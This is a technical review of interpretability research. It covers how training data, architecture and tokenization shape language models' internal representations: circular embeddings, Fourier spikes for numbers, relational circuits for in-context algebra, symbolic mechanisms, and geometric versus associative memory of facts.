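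The information came from the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. In a mathematical model of this effect, the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the edit always affects the same 144 entries. With enough seasonal words, the edit is too small to disturb the strongest eigenvectors. In practice, a matrix of the twelve months and only ten seasonal words was enough to recover the circle, but a matrix of the months and the words "one" to "seventeen" was not.

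The circle survives only if the embeddings have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words, here 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words. In the simplest version of the theory, embeddings with enough dimensions would reproduce the edited matrix exactly, zeros included. Deleting real sentences could also do more damage than editing the matrix, because some of those sentences also mention skiing or beaches. Even so, a developer probably couldn't prevent the circle just by filtering out text that mentions two months together.

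### Chords and stars

Moving every month forward by one leaves the intervals between months unchanged, so it is a symmetry of the statistics. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the theory to many other kinds of symmetry, including the rotations of a sphere. If the association scores have a symmetry, that symmetry determines which shapes the embeddings can take, and the text determines only how large each component is.

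One test used the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. The relevant symmetries are transposition, which shifts every note by the same amount, and inversion, which swaps major and minor chords. A matrix with exactly these symmetries accounted for 82% of the variation in how often chords occurred together, far more than with any of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords. The theory then predicts two interleaved circles, one of major and one of minor chords, in the order musicians call the circle of fifths. The average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual positions was 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match.

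Another test used 188 stars and constellations. If the association between two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the strongest components of the embeddings should place the objects on a sphere, and weaker components should follow more complicated waves over its surface. Storan and colleagues found both patterns in the activations of Mistral Large 2, a language model with 123 billion parameters. The cosine similarity with the true positions on the sphere was 0.92, compared with 0.12 when they shuffled the objects.

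The link to text is weaker in this case. Storan and colleagues searched 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which objects that are close in the sky also tended to occur close together in the text. About one book in 24 would pass their criterion by chance. For embeddings based on those four, the similarity was 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. Because they selected the books for this property, the result shows only that some astronomy writing contains the sphere. A much larger sample of Wikipedia showed no sign of it. The theory also doesn't cover word families without an approximate symmetry, and Storan and colleagues expect many of these.

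### Spikes in the embeddings of numbers

Language models' embeddings of numbers in ordinary text show a similar periodic pattern. A Fourier transform of the embeddings for 0, 1, 2 and so on measures how strongly they repeat at each interval. It has peaks, called *Fourier spikes*, at periods of 2, 5 and 10. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that models with these spikes often have not sorted numbers by their last digit or by whether they are even or odd.

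The spikes appeared in every system Fu and colleagues examined, including transformers, other kinds of language model and simple word embeddings. They also appeared without any model, in a list of how often each number occurs in the training text. People write some numbers more often than others, and round numbers come at regular intervals. An embedding that reflected only how common each number is could therefore have the same spikes.

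To test whether the embeddings have a more useful structure, Fu and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the remainder when a number is divided by T. For T = 10, this is the number's last digit. They scored the probe with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect prediction. A score of 85 for the last digit corresponds to an accuracy of about 87%.

They also proved that a spike is necessary for a successful probe but not sufficient. Suppose that each number's embedding is a single value:

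e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit)

If A is 1 and B is 0.001, the numbers from 0 to 999 that end in 3 have values from 3.000 to 3.099, and those that end in 4 have values from 4.000 to 4.099. A linear probe can separate them perfectly. If B is 20 instead, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 have the values 3, 23 and 43, while 4, 14 and 24 have the values 4, 24 and 44. The groups are so mixed that no linear probe can get more than 10.9% right, compared with 10% for guessing.

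The spike is equally strong in both cases because its strength depends on how far apart the averages of the ten groups are, and these stay exactly 1 apart whatever the value of B. The probe's success also depends on how widely the numbers are scattered within each group, which the size of the spike does not measure.

Fu and colleagues include Nanda and colleagues' work among the studies that inferred modular structure from Fourier spectra. The criticism is weaker for that work, because Nanda and colleagues also showed by ablation that their model depended on the frequencies they had found. The criticism applies to any study that examines only the spectrum.

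### Which features of text make numbers separable

Fu and colleagues then trained transformers with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web pages, changing one feature of the data at a time. Every whole number from 0 to 999 had its own token. Their changes were of four kinds:

- *Fewer numbers in view.* They divided each text into segments with at most one, two or eight numbers, and the model could not see from one segment into another.
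- *Shorter context.* They cut the text into windows of 2, 4, 8 or 64 tokens, instead of the usual 1,024.
- *Swapped numbers.* They replaced the numbers in each text with a run of numbers from other documents. The order of the numbers stayed realistic, but they no longer had anything to do with the words around them.
- *Random numbers.* They replaced every number with a random one, keeping only how common each number was overall.

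| Training condition | Probe score for the last digit |
| --- | --- |
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in view | 77.2 |
| At most two numbers in view | 53.0 |
| One number in view | 45.0 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Context of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Swapped numbers | 28.8 |
| Random numbers | About 0 |

The Fourier spikes were almost identical in all ten conditions, but the probe scores fell from 85.4 to zero, so the text around numbers makes them separable, not how often they appear. The model scored 45.0 with one number in view, when it could learn only from the surrounding words, and 28.8 with swapped numbers, when it could learn only from other numbers. It needed both sources of information and a long context to reach its best score.

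Separable structure appeared only for remainders that suit the decimal system. On the original text, the probe scored 96.1 for even and odd numbers and 63.5 for division by 5, but it was near chance for division by 3, 7 or 9. A number's last digit determines its remainder after division by either 2 or 5, but for 5 a linear probe has to put numbers ending in 2 and 7 in the same group, which it can do only if the embeddings happen to be arranged suitably. In eight existing models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, scores for 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect. Only the largest, DeepSeek-V3, scored well for 7.

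Both the spikes and the probe scores rose smoothly during training, without the sudden change seen in grokking. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the text, which keeps giving the model new examples instead of a small fixed set it could memorize.

They also fine-tuned two of the models to add long numbers. The one trained on the original text learned much faster than the one trained on random numbers. This suggests that separable embeddings are useful but doesn't prove it, since the model trained on random numbers will also have missed everything else a model can learn about numbers from text.

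### The same text in other architectures

Changing the model had as large an effect as changing the text. Fu and colleagues trained four architectures on the original data. Three of these, Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2 and the LSTM, keep a running summary of the text instead of accessing each earlier token directly. The LSTM is a recurrent network from the 1990s, and the other two are recent designs. They also compared AdamW and Muon, two *optimizers* (algorithms that adjust the weights during training).

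| Architecture | Last-digit score with Muon | Last-digit score with AdamW |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | Not reported | About 0 |

The LSTM had a stronger spike at period 10 than the transformer, yet the probe could not recover the last digit from its embeddings at all. As in the example with B = 20, the scatter within each group hid the differences between the groups. An LSTM with four layers instead of twelve did no better. Fu and colleagues then added *residual connections*, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it. The scores rose to 39 for the last digit and 85 for even and odd numbers. Of the two optimizers, Muon gave better results for the transformer and Gated DeltaNet but slightly worse results for Mamba-2.

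*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) found a related difference between small transformers and recurrent networks. Both learned to predict the next move of a walker on a grid who had to be at a certain place after 20 steps, and both reached the lowest possible loss. In the transformers, a linear probe could read the walker's position and the time directly after the first attention layer, before later layers turned them into a prediction. The recurrent networks had to track the same information, but it was not as clearly readable at any separate stage of their computation. Structure in the data therefore does not guarantee that a model will represent it in a form that is easy to read.

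### Addition with one token or several

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers of the same size only on addition. In one version, the numbers had up to nine digits and each token held three digits, so the model adds 123,456 and 900,700 in pieces. For the last three digits, 456 + 700 = 1,156, so it writes 156 and carries 1. Each piece of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, even though the task is ordinary addition. Models trained with either optimizer developed sharp spikes at the expected periods, and the probe scores for 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect.

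In the other version, both numbers and their sum were below 1,000, so each was a single token. No sum wrapped around, and nothing in the data favoured one period over another. The models' embeddings differed between optimizers and random seeds, and the probe scores stayed near chance. With AdamW, the model grokked with one seed and never generalized with the other. The successful run shows that a model can learn to add without separable remainders.

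The two versions also differed in the length of the numbers, so Fu and colleagues compared them using six-digit addition in both cases. The spikes and separable groups appeared with three digits per token, but not with up to six digits per token, where most numbers were single tokens. How developers divide text into tokens is part of preparing training data, and in this comparison it determined whether the geometric features formed.

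The number system affected which remainders became separable. Probes scored perfectly on remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 in models trained on addition in base 10, and on remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 in models trained in base 15. In base 16, the spikes fell at arbitrary periods and the probes did no better than chance. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that addition modulo 10 splits into two independent smaller problems, modulo 2 and modulo 5, while addition modulo 16 cannot be split in this way. This explanation cannot be complete, because Nanda and colleagues' model learned to add modulo 113 on circles even though 113 is prime and cannot be split either.

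## Symbols with changing meanings and relational rules

A model can add on a fixed circle only if each token always stands for the same number. In school algebra, x may be 3 in one problem and 12 in the next, so a student has to work out its value from the equations. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained transformers on arithmetic in which the meaning of every token similarly changes from one sequence to the next. The models learned *relational*, or symbolic, strategies, which use only the relations between tokens in the prompt.

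### Arithmetic with reassigned letters

The arithmetic comes from *finite groups*. A finite group is a finite set of elements with an operation that combines any two of them into an element of the same set. The operation has to meet three conditions:

- Brackets make no difference, so (a·b)·c equals a·(b·c). This is associativity.
- One element, the identity, leaves every element unchanged.
- Every element has an inverse, which combines with it to give the identity.

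The hours on a clock form a group under addition. Adding 12 hours changes nothing, and adding 9 hours undoes adding 3. Groups that work like addition modulo n are *cyclic*. A *dihedral* group contains the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon. The order of these operations can matter, since rotating a square 90 degrees and then flipping it gives a different result from flipping it first.

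Todd and colleagues used the cyclic groups with three to ten elements and the dihedral groups of the triangle, square and pentagon. For each training sequence, they picked one or more groups, gave every element its own letter from a set of 16, and wrote out 200 random facts such as "st = r". The main model had four layers with eight attention heads each and learned to predict the next token.

Suppose that r, s and t stand for the numbers of addition modulo 3. The answer to "st =" depends on the assignment:

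| What r, s and t stand for | Answer to "st =" |
| --- | --- |
| 0, 1 and 2 | r |
| 1, 0 and 2 | t |
| 2, 1 and 0 | s |

There are six possible assignments, and each letter is the answer in two of them. The embedding of s therefore cannot store useful information about its value and only has to keep s distinct from the other letters. *Context Staircase* (2026) found that, early in training, the arrangement of embeddings largely follows the distribution of answers associated with each token. With random assignments, that distribution has the same shape for every letter, so it does not favor arranging the letters in a circle.

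### Ways to answer from the prompt

Todd and colleagues considered five strategies that could answer a question such as "st =":

- *Verbatim copying.* The prompt already contains "st = r", so the model copies r.
- *Commutative copying.* The prompt contains "ts = r", and the model copies r from that. This always works in cyclic groups but not in dihedral ones.
- *Identity recognition.* If the question contains the identity, the answer is the other letter. The fact "sr = s" shows that r is the identity, so "rt" must equal t.
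- *Closure-based cancellation.* The model lists the letters in the group and rules out those that cannot be the answer.
- *Associative composition.* The model chains facts together. From "uv = t", "su = w" and "wv = r", it follows that st = s(uv) = (su)v = wv = r.

Cancellation can find an answer that no earlier fact gives. Suppose that the prompt contains "sr = s" and "ss = t" and asks for "st":

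1. The answer must belong to the same group as s and t. The letters that have appeared with them are r, s and t.
2. In a group, combining s with different elements always gives different results. Since sr is s and ss is t, st can be neither s nor t.
3. Only r is left.

This matches the first row of the table, where 1 + 2 = 0 modulo 3. But the method works only if every element of the group has already appeared in the prompt. In the cyclic group with four elements, r = 0, s = 1 and t = 2 also satisfy both facts, but then st = 3, and the letter for 3 has not appeared yet.

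### What the model can solve

A question can often be answered with several strategies, so Todd and colleagues built five test sets, each with the facts that one strategy needs. All but the first leave out exact repeats of the question, and the last three also leave out its reversed form. The researchers also wrote a program for each strategy and measured the share of ordinary questions that it could answer and the earlier programs could not. They averaged these shares over prompts of different lengths.

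| Strategy | Share of ordinary questions | Share when copying is impossible | Model's accuracy on the test set, 50 facts | Model's accuracy on the test set, 200 facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verbatim copying | 67.9% | – | 100% | 100% |
| Commutative copying | 12.1% | – | 98% | 99% |
| Identity recognition | 4.2% | 28.7% | 99% | 98% |
| Cancellation | 2.7% | 39.1% | 97% | 76% |
| Associative composition | 3.6% | 16.9% | 60% | 40% |
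| All five programs | 90.4% | 84.7% | | |
| The model | 92.4% | 87.3% | | |

Copying alone could answer about 80% of ordinary questions, so the second column is more informative. The shares show how many questions each strategy could solve, but not whether the model used that strategy. They also depend on the order of the programs, because associative composition gets credit only for questions that cancellation could not answer. The model did slightly better than all five programs combined, so it may have learned something else as well.

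Scores on associativity were weak, but they ranged from 52% to 88% among models that had learned the task and differed in their numbers of layers, heads and dimensions.

The model first learned which letters belong together, then how to copy, then identity recognition and cancellation at about the same time, and finally associative composition. Models that saw only one group per training sequence were the slowest to learn to answer questions that copying cannot solve, and models that saw more groups per sequence tended to answer them more accurately. Todd and colleagues suggest that sequences with fewer groups repeat more facts, so copying works more often.

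### Interventions on the circuits

To find the circuit for copying, Todd and colleagues patched each head's output from a prompt that allowed copying into one that did not. Patching one head in the last layer raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average, while patching any other head raised it by no more than 0.08. The same head also carries out commutative copying, with an effect of 0.48.

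This head copies whether or not the result is right. In dihedral groups, where reversing a fact can change its answer, the letter the head promoted most was correct only 32.5% of the time in the commutative test, but in 97% of cases it was the letter the head attended to. Inserting a false copy of a fact into the prompt made the head promote the false answer too.

Identity recognition combines two operations. One head raises the scores of both letters in the question. The copying head, when it has nothing to copy, lowers the score of the letter that earlier facts show to be the identity, which leaves the other letter as the answer. Todd and colleagues found a direction in the activations that separates identity questions from the rest and tested it on 5,000 questions without an identity:

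- Adding this direction made the model answer with one of the two letters in the question 99.2% of the time. It raised both about equally.
- When the prompt also contained a false fact that made the left letter look like the identity, the model chose the right letter 96.1% of the time. With a false fact about the right letter, it chose the left one 79.6% of the time.
- When the prompt contained a false identity fact, subtracting the direction instead restored the correct answer 97.0% of the time.

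Cancellation requires a set of candidates and a set of letters to rule out. If the model represents them separately, a researcher should be able to replace one without changing the other. Todd and colleagues trained a 16-dimensional subspace of the last attention layer's output to carry the candidates from one prompt into another. The model then gave the answer expected from the new candidates and the old exclusions 99.8% of the time.

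A second subspace did the same for the exclusions when the researchers left out identity questions. With those questions included, it worked only about 75% of the time, which fits the other evidence that the model handles identity separately. Subspaces in most other parts of the model had little effect on the set of candidates. This comparison matters because the researchers trained the subspaces to produce these results, and success would mean little if it were possible anywhere in the model.

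### Unseen groups and weaker rules

Todd and colleagues then tested the model on questions it could not answer by copying. These questions used three eight-element groups that were absent from training, and structures that keep only some of the rules of a group.

| Structure | What it guarantees | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unseen groups | All the group rules | Nearly perfect |
| Semigroup | Associativity | Nearly perfect with enough facts |
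| Quasigroup | Cancellation | At most about 50% |
| Magma | Neither | Near zero |

With about 50 facts, the model reached 100% accuracy on the quasigroup questions that cancellation can answer, so it can use cancellation outside groups. Its failure on magmas is also consistent with using cancellation, because cancellation would often rule out the correct answer there.

The semigroup result is harder to explain. A semigroup need not obey cancellation, and associativity was the model's weakest skill. Perhaps many small semigroups have very repetitive tables, which would make the answers easy to guess.

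### Whether changing meanings cause the switch

Todd and colleagues conclude that relational strategies emerge when tokens carry no consistent meaning. Part of this follows from the design, since an embedding can't store a letter's value if the letter has no fixed value. But the earlier studies that found circular features also differed in other ways, so the lack of consistent meaning may not fully explain the contrast.

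| | Nanda and colleagues | Todd and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Groups | One, with 113 elements | Eleven, with at most ten elements |
| Other facts in the prompt | None | Up to 199 |
| Layers | One | Four |
| Meaning of tokens | Fixed | New in every sequence |

Facts in the prompt make copying possible whether or not the letters have fixed meanings. Small groups make cancellation easier because all their elements soon appear. Either difference could favour relational strategies. However, Todd and colleagues cite a 2024 study by He and colleagues, which also examined in-context learning of modular arithmetic but used tokens that kept some fixed structure. The models in that study arranged their representations in circles of circles, so examples in the prompt do not by themselves prevent models from learning geometric features.

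A controlled test would keep the model, the groups and the 200 facts the same and vary only the share of sequences that use one fixed assignment of letters. Todd and colleagues did not run this test, and no one seems to have published one for groups. The result is hard to predict because copying would still answer most questions even if every letter had a fixed value.

The researchers never let one letter stand for the identity in training, so that they could test an assignment the model had not seen. Probes that detected whether cancellation had ruled out a letter were 77% accurate for this letter and 81% to 87% accurate for the others. The model may treat this letter differently, but a single letter is weak evidence.

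### Tokens with only one role

The closest controlled test uses a simpler task. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) trained models on patterns of the form ABA and ABB. After "dog cup dog pen hat", the model should answer "pen", because the first three words follow ABA. After "dog cup cup pen hat", it should answer "hat".

Li and Webb varied the share of tokens that had only one role in training. Half of these tokens appeared only as A and half only as B. If every token has a single role, the model doesn't need to compare tokens, because when the token in third position is one that appears only as A, the pattern must be ABA. In an out-of-distribution test, they swapped the roles, so a model that had memorized them would choose the wrong pattern.

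They also intervened on the models, which had the same architecture as GPT-2 small. They averaged the activations at the third token separately over many ABA prompts and many ABB prompts, then added the difference between the two averages to the activations for a new prompt. The *flip rate* is the share of prompts for which this produces the answer that fits the other pattern. A high rate means the model represents the pattern separately from the particular tokens and uses it to answer.

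As the share of single-role tokens rose from 0% to 100%, the flip rate fell from 98% to nearly zero, while accuracy on prompts like those in training stayed close to 100%. Li and Webb measured the flip rate on prompts with swapped roles, so this measure isn't fully independent of the models' failure in the out-of-distribution test.

Fixed roles did not always lead to memorization. When every token had a single role, models failed the swapped test with a vocabulary of 100 tokens but passed it with a much larger one. Thousands of separate roles are probably harder to learn than the pattern itself. Chan and colleagues similarly found that models use the prompt more when there are more characters.

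Training time and model size also affected the flip rate. In a 12-layer model with 50 tokens and no fixed roles, the flip rate was still 0% when accuracy levelled off, and it rose only after about 6.5 times as many steps. A two-layer model with about 530,000 parameters took longer to learn the task, but its flip rate was already 96% when it did. Li and Webb think the smaller model lacked the capacity for the statistical solution.

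The architecture made little difference. A network with no attention reached a flip rate of 100% when trained with 10,000 tokens. But in Fu and colleagues' experiments with numbers, changing the architecture could remove the useful structure entirely.

In a second task, models read two name-attribute pairs, such as "Alice friendly Bob tall", and had to recall which attribute went with a name. The flip rate fell from 100% to 44% when each token could appear only as a name or only as an attribute.

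These experiments show that stable token properties can displace a relational mechanism without changing training accuracy. The strategy that replaced it was a memorized association between tokens and roles, not a circular arrangement. The experiments therefore support Todd and colleagues' general conclusion but do not test whether fixed values would bring back Fourier circuits.

### What reassignment leaves open

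Changing the meanings of symbols doesn't remove regularities in their positions. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) trained a 12-layer model with 37.8 million parameters on short programs. A program might contain the lines "k = 2", "j = k" and "w = j", followed by a query for the value of w. Each program gave the letters new values and included other assignments as distractors.

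The model first learned to answer with the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This raised its accuracy from 12% to 56%, because the programs tended to place the starting values of long chains near the top. Much later, it learned to follow the chain, and its accuracy rose above 99.9%. Patching showed that it had kept the early shortcut. When the answer was on the first line of a program with a chain of two or more steps, the model moved that number straight to the end of the program. Otherwise, it passed the value along the chain. The shortcut was useful on the training data but often wrong, so learning the general method could still improve accuracy.

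A model that can handle any assignment of familiar symbols may still fail on symbols it has never seen. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained ten-layer models with 60 to 75 million parameters on logic problems. Given the rule "if A then B" and the fact A, the model had to derive B and write out its reasoning. The symbols in each problem were drawn at random from a pool of 150 to 9,600.

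The standard transformer solved new problems with familiar symbols but failed when even one symbol was new. It had learned never to output tokens that were absent from training. The output weights for these tokens had also become almost identical, so the model could barely distinguish new symbols from each other. Lazić and colleagues prove that weight decay makes such weights converge once a model fits its data well enough.

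A larger pool of symbols helped only in combination with other changes. Adding attention heads that pass input embeddings directly to the output let models trained on the largest pool handle one new symbol, but not a problem with only new symbols. Freezing the embeddings, or resetting them throughout training, let models handle those problems too if the data were diverse enough. Anand and colleagues' temporary forgetting worked only with the extra heads. Todd and colleagues tested their model on the same 16 letters it had trained on, so their results do not show that it could use new letters.

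The same effect appears in Google's Gemma 3 language models, which have 99 tokens reserved for later use. In the one-billion-parameter version, the average cosine similarity between these tokens was 0.78, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. When fine-tuned on logic problems, that model took about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy with the reserved tokens as symbols, but fewer than 500 with letters or adjectives. In the largest version, with 27 billion parameters, the similarity of the reserved tokens was only 0.24.

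### Arbitrary labels in language models

In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models on 22 classification datasets from which they had removed stable label meanings. In a normal prompt, the model might have to label a film review "positive" or "negative". They removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as "foo" and "bar", drawn from a set of about 30,000, so the model had to work out the task from the examples.

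They then tested the models on 11 other datasets. Guessing gave 42.4%.

| Model size | Instructions and normal labels, before and after | No instructions and arbitrary labels, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion | 63.9% → 57.6% | 44.2% → 52.8% |
| 62 billion | 74.3% → 75.5% | 50.5% → 60.3% |
| 540 billion | 82.2% → 84.4% | 58.1% → 63.6% |

The smallest model got better at using the examples but worse at using ordinary labels. The larger models improved at both. All the models also got better at finding rules for transforming lists of numbers, though the tuning data contained no such tasks.

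A harder test swapped the labels in the prompt, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and negative reviews "positive". Before symbol tuning, the models scored far below chance because they followed the usual meanings. Tuning raised their accuracy by 26 to 34 percentage points, but only to about chance on average. On some datasets, the tuned models did follow the swapped labels. On others, a score near chance may mean only that the usual meanings influenced the models less than before.

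Wei and colleagues also varied the share of symbol-tuning data in a mixture with ordinary instruction data, for models of up to 62 billion parameters. A 16% share produced most of the change in the ordinary tests, and larger shares made little further difference, but the ability to follow swapped labels kept improving as the share grew. This is the closest language-model study to the missing experiment, but the two kinds of data differed in their instructions as well as their labels, and Wei and colleagues did not look for a change in the circuits.

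### Memorization or symbol processing in Pythia

Ordinary web text mixes words whose meaning rarely changes, such as "Paris", with words like "she" or "the defendant", which refer to someone different in each document. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models trained on such text learn in context by memorization or by processing symbols. It tested Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and several LLaMA models.

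In the simplest task, the prompt contained ten random tokens and a target token, then ten unrelated tokens, and then the first ten again. The model then had to produce the target. Accuracy was 5% at 70 million parameters, 52% at 160 million and 99% at 410 million. As in Olsson and colleagues' tests, the random strings practically rule out memorized answers.

But accuracy depended on which tokens the strings contained. Niu and colleagues estimated how common a token is from its place in the tokenizer's list, where common tokens tend to come first. Accuracy was lower for tokens later in the list, with a correlation of −0.76 between position and accuracy in the largest Pythia model. The accuracy gap between common and rare tokens was similar in models of different sizes and stopped shrinking after about 20,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

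Small changes to the task also lowered accuracy. Inserting ten random tokens before the last token of the pattern, with different ones each time the pattern appeared, reduced the largest Pythia model's accuracy from 99.9% to 70.7%. In another task, the model had to copy the word at a particular place in a list of four. It scored 90% for the last word and 78% for the first, but only 22% for the second and 30% for the third.

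Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither memorization nor a symbolic algorithm. The first claim is well supported, at least for copying, but the second depends on how strictly one defines a symbolic algorithm. A computer program that copies tokens works equally well on every token, and these models clearly don't. But a circuit could apply a relational rule and still make mistakes because the model has learned poor representations of rare tokens.

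Lazić and colleagues' results make this explanation plausible, since tokens that never occur in training become hard to tell apart and to output, and very rare tokens may have the same problems to a lesser degree. Niu and colleagues did not trace the copying circuit. Patching the induction heads on strings of rare tokens could show whether the heads fail to find the earlier match, or find it but fail to produce the right token.

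## Facts stored as a lookup table or as a map

A model can use a relational rule to answer "In which city was Marie Curie born?" only if the prompt contains the fact. Otherwise it must have memorized the answer, because it can't infer one person's birthplace from other people's. A model can memorize isolated facts like this in more than one way, and the way it does so affects whether it can combine them or use them in a new context.

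### Two ways to store the same links

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues treat a set of facts as a *graph* in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2026). The items are nodes, and each fact is an edge between two of them. Given a node u, the model scores every node v, and the nodes linked to u should score highest.

An *associative memory* works like a lookup table:

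score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), where W is the sum of Φ(a)Φ(b)ᵀ over all linked pairs (a, b)

Φ(u) is the embedding of u. The embeddings are arbitrary labels, nearly at right angles to one another, and all the facts are in the matrix W. A *geometric memory* works more like a map. In its simplest form, it has no table:

score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

The embeddings themselves now hold the facts, because nodes that are close in the graph have similar embeddings.

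Suppose six stations, A to F, lie on a circular railway line, and the training data contain only the links between neighbours. In the associative memory, each station has its own direction. In the geometric memory, the stations are 60° apart on a circle of radius 1, so the score for two stations is the cosine of the angle between them.

| Pair of stations | Steps apart | Associative score | Geometric score |
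| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A and C | 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| A and D | 3 | 0 | −1 |

Both memories rank A's neighbours above the other stations, so both fit the data. Only the geometric memory also places C closer to A than D is, although neither pair occurs in training. A's geometric score with itself is 1, which is higher than its score with B, but Noroozizadeh and colleagues note that networks usually learn an extra circuit that prevents them from answering with the input.

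### Finding a path in memorized links

To see whether models use such a map, Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained them on a *path-star graph*, in which thousands of separate paths of equal length lead out from one central node. Given the last node of a path, the model had to write out the path from the centre. The first step is the hardest, because a model using a lookup table would have to trace the path back to the centre one node at a time before writing anything.

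The training data contained every edge as a separate two-node example, in both directions, and complete paths for 75% of the end nodes. The test used the other 25%, whose paths the model had seen only as separate edges.

Transformers with 12 layers found these unseen paths with up to 100% accuracy, on graphs of up to about 50,000 nodes. In a graph with 10,000 paths, a random guess at the first step would be right one time in 10,000. Accuracy was still as high as 100% when the path examples trained the model on only the first step. Mamba, an architecture without attention, also succeeded.

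The first and last nodes of a path had more similar embeddings than nodes from different paths, which suggests that the model could choose the first step that best matched the end node. This takes one comparison instead of a long chain of lookups. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the embeddings at random values, the model failed even after 50,000 passes through the data. Models also stayed at chance when the graph was in the prompt instead of the weights, even with 20 paths or fewer.

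On these large graphs, models trained only on edges leading away from the centre struggled to produce paths in either direction. Models trained only on edges leading towards the centre could often trace a path from its outer end back to the centre, but could not write it from the centre outwards. This resembles the *reversal curse*, in which a language model trained on "A is B" fails to answer questions about B. Noroozizadeh and colleagues do not know whether leaving out one direction damages the map or only the model's ability to use it. On small graphs, a map formed even when the training edges ran in only one direction.

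### What the data decide and what training does by default

Maps also formed in models trained only on edges, so path examples aren't necessary for a map to form, even though a map helps with finding paths. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned these models on path-finding, accuracy on unseen paths was briefly high and then usually collapsed.

Limited storage space doesn't explain why the models learn maps either. An earlier theoretical estimate puts the capacity of one MLP layer in these models at about 160,000 associations, more than the number of edges in the graph. On small graphs, the same networks learned a lookup table when the researchers froze the embeddings, and they learned maps without weight decay or any similar penalty.

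Ease of learning does not explain why training produces a map instead of a lookup table. In a wide network, a lookup table for a small graph took two training steps to learn, while a map took 100 or more. The map is also not much more compact, because a table's size depends on the number of edges and a map's on the number of nodes, and these are almost equal in a ring or a path-star graph. Noroozizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the map might still be simpler by a subtler measure.

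Their own partial explanation comes from a model that has only embeddings, so it cannot hold an ordinary lookup table. During training, its embeddings lined up with the graph's strongest eigenvectors, apart from the constant one. For a ring, these are a sine and a cosine that complete one cycle around the ring, the same waves that place the seasons on a circle. They vary slowly from node to node, so they contain information about nodes many steps apart. The weaker eigenvectors faded until the remaining ones produced no further change in the weights.

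Unlike in Karkada and colleagues' theory, the weaker patterns disappeared even though the embeddings had 100 dimensions, far more than the number of nodes. This *spectral bias* explains what the map looks like and how it can arise from local links, but not why a transformer learns a map when it could use a table. Transformers' maps were also less orderly than those of the simple model, perhaps because transformers store some links associatively.

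The training data determine which map a model can form. If the facts connect items in a ring, the map is a circle. A list of unconnected facts, such as countries and their capitals, has no long-range structure to map, so a lookup table describes it well enough. Training settings can also affect whether a map forms. Trained on the same ring of 15 nodes, one network formed a map when its initial embeddings had a standard deviation of 0.02 and a lookup table when they had a standard deviation of 1. A higher learning rate or strong weight decay restored the map.

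Adding links from each node to itself to the training data made the map cleaner. It mostly removed a zigzag pattern in some embeddings, where neighbours were far apart and nodes two steps away were close together. All these results come from artificial graphs, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe the evidence for similar reasoning over facts in natural language as mixed.

### Several attributes in one embedding

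Facts about people usually involve several relations, such as birthplace and occupation. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied models that memorize random answers for N subjects with R relations each. They proved that a one-layer transformer can do this with embeddings of 6R log N + 1 dimensions and a small MLP. Doubling N therefore adds only a fixed number of dimensions.

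The construction divides each subject's embedding into R blocks and stores a code for one answer in each. One block of Marie Curie's embedding would contain the code for "Warsaw" and another the code for "physicist". When the question concerns her birthplace, the MLP suppresses every block except the one containing the code for "Warsaw". The logarithm arises because a code needs only about log N digits to distinguish N possible answers. The facts still take up space, because every subject needs its own embedding, but they are no longer in the MLP.

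Trained models learned a similar solution, but their embeddings superposed (added together) the attributes instead of storing them in separate blocks. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, models with trainable embeddings memorized all 65,536 facts at 128 dimensions, while models with frozen random embeddings needed 512. A linear probe could read each attribute from the trainable embeddings, but not from the frozen ones.

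Ravfogel and colleagues then replaced all the facts with new random ones. They left the MLP unchanged and calculated new subject embeddings from the probes, without further training. The model answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts correctly. An MLP that stored the old facts would have scored at chance, so this one had learned a general procedure for selecting an attribute.

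The two kinds of memory also lead to different errors when a model lacks the capacity to store every fact. At 48 dimensions, a model with trainable embeddings got 59% of answers right, and 84% of its errors were other attributes of the same subject. In a frozen-embedding model with similar accuracy, 39% of errors were of this kind. This difference could help researchers tell the two apart from outputs alone.

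In five pretrained language models, linear probes could also predict many of a subject's attributes from the activations at its name, most accurately in the middle and later layers. This evidence is only correlational, because Ravfogel and colleagues did not intervene on these models.

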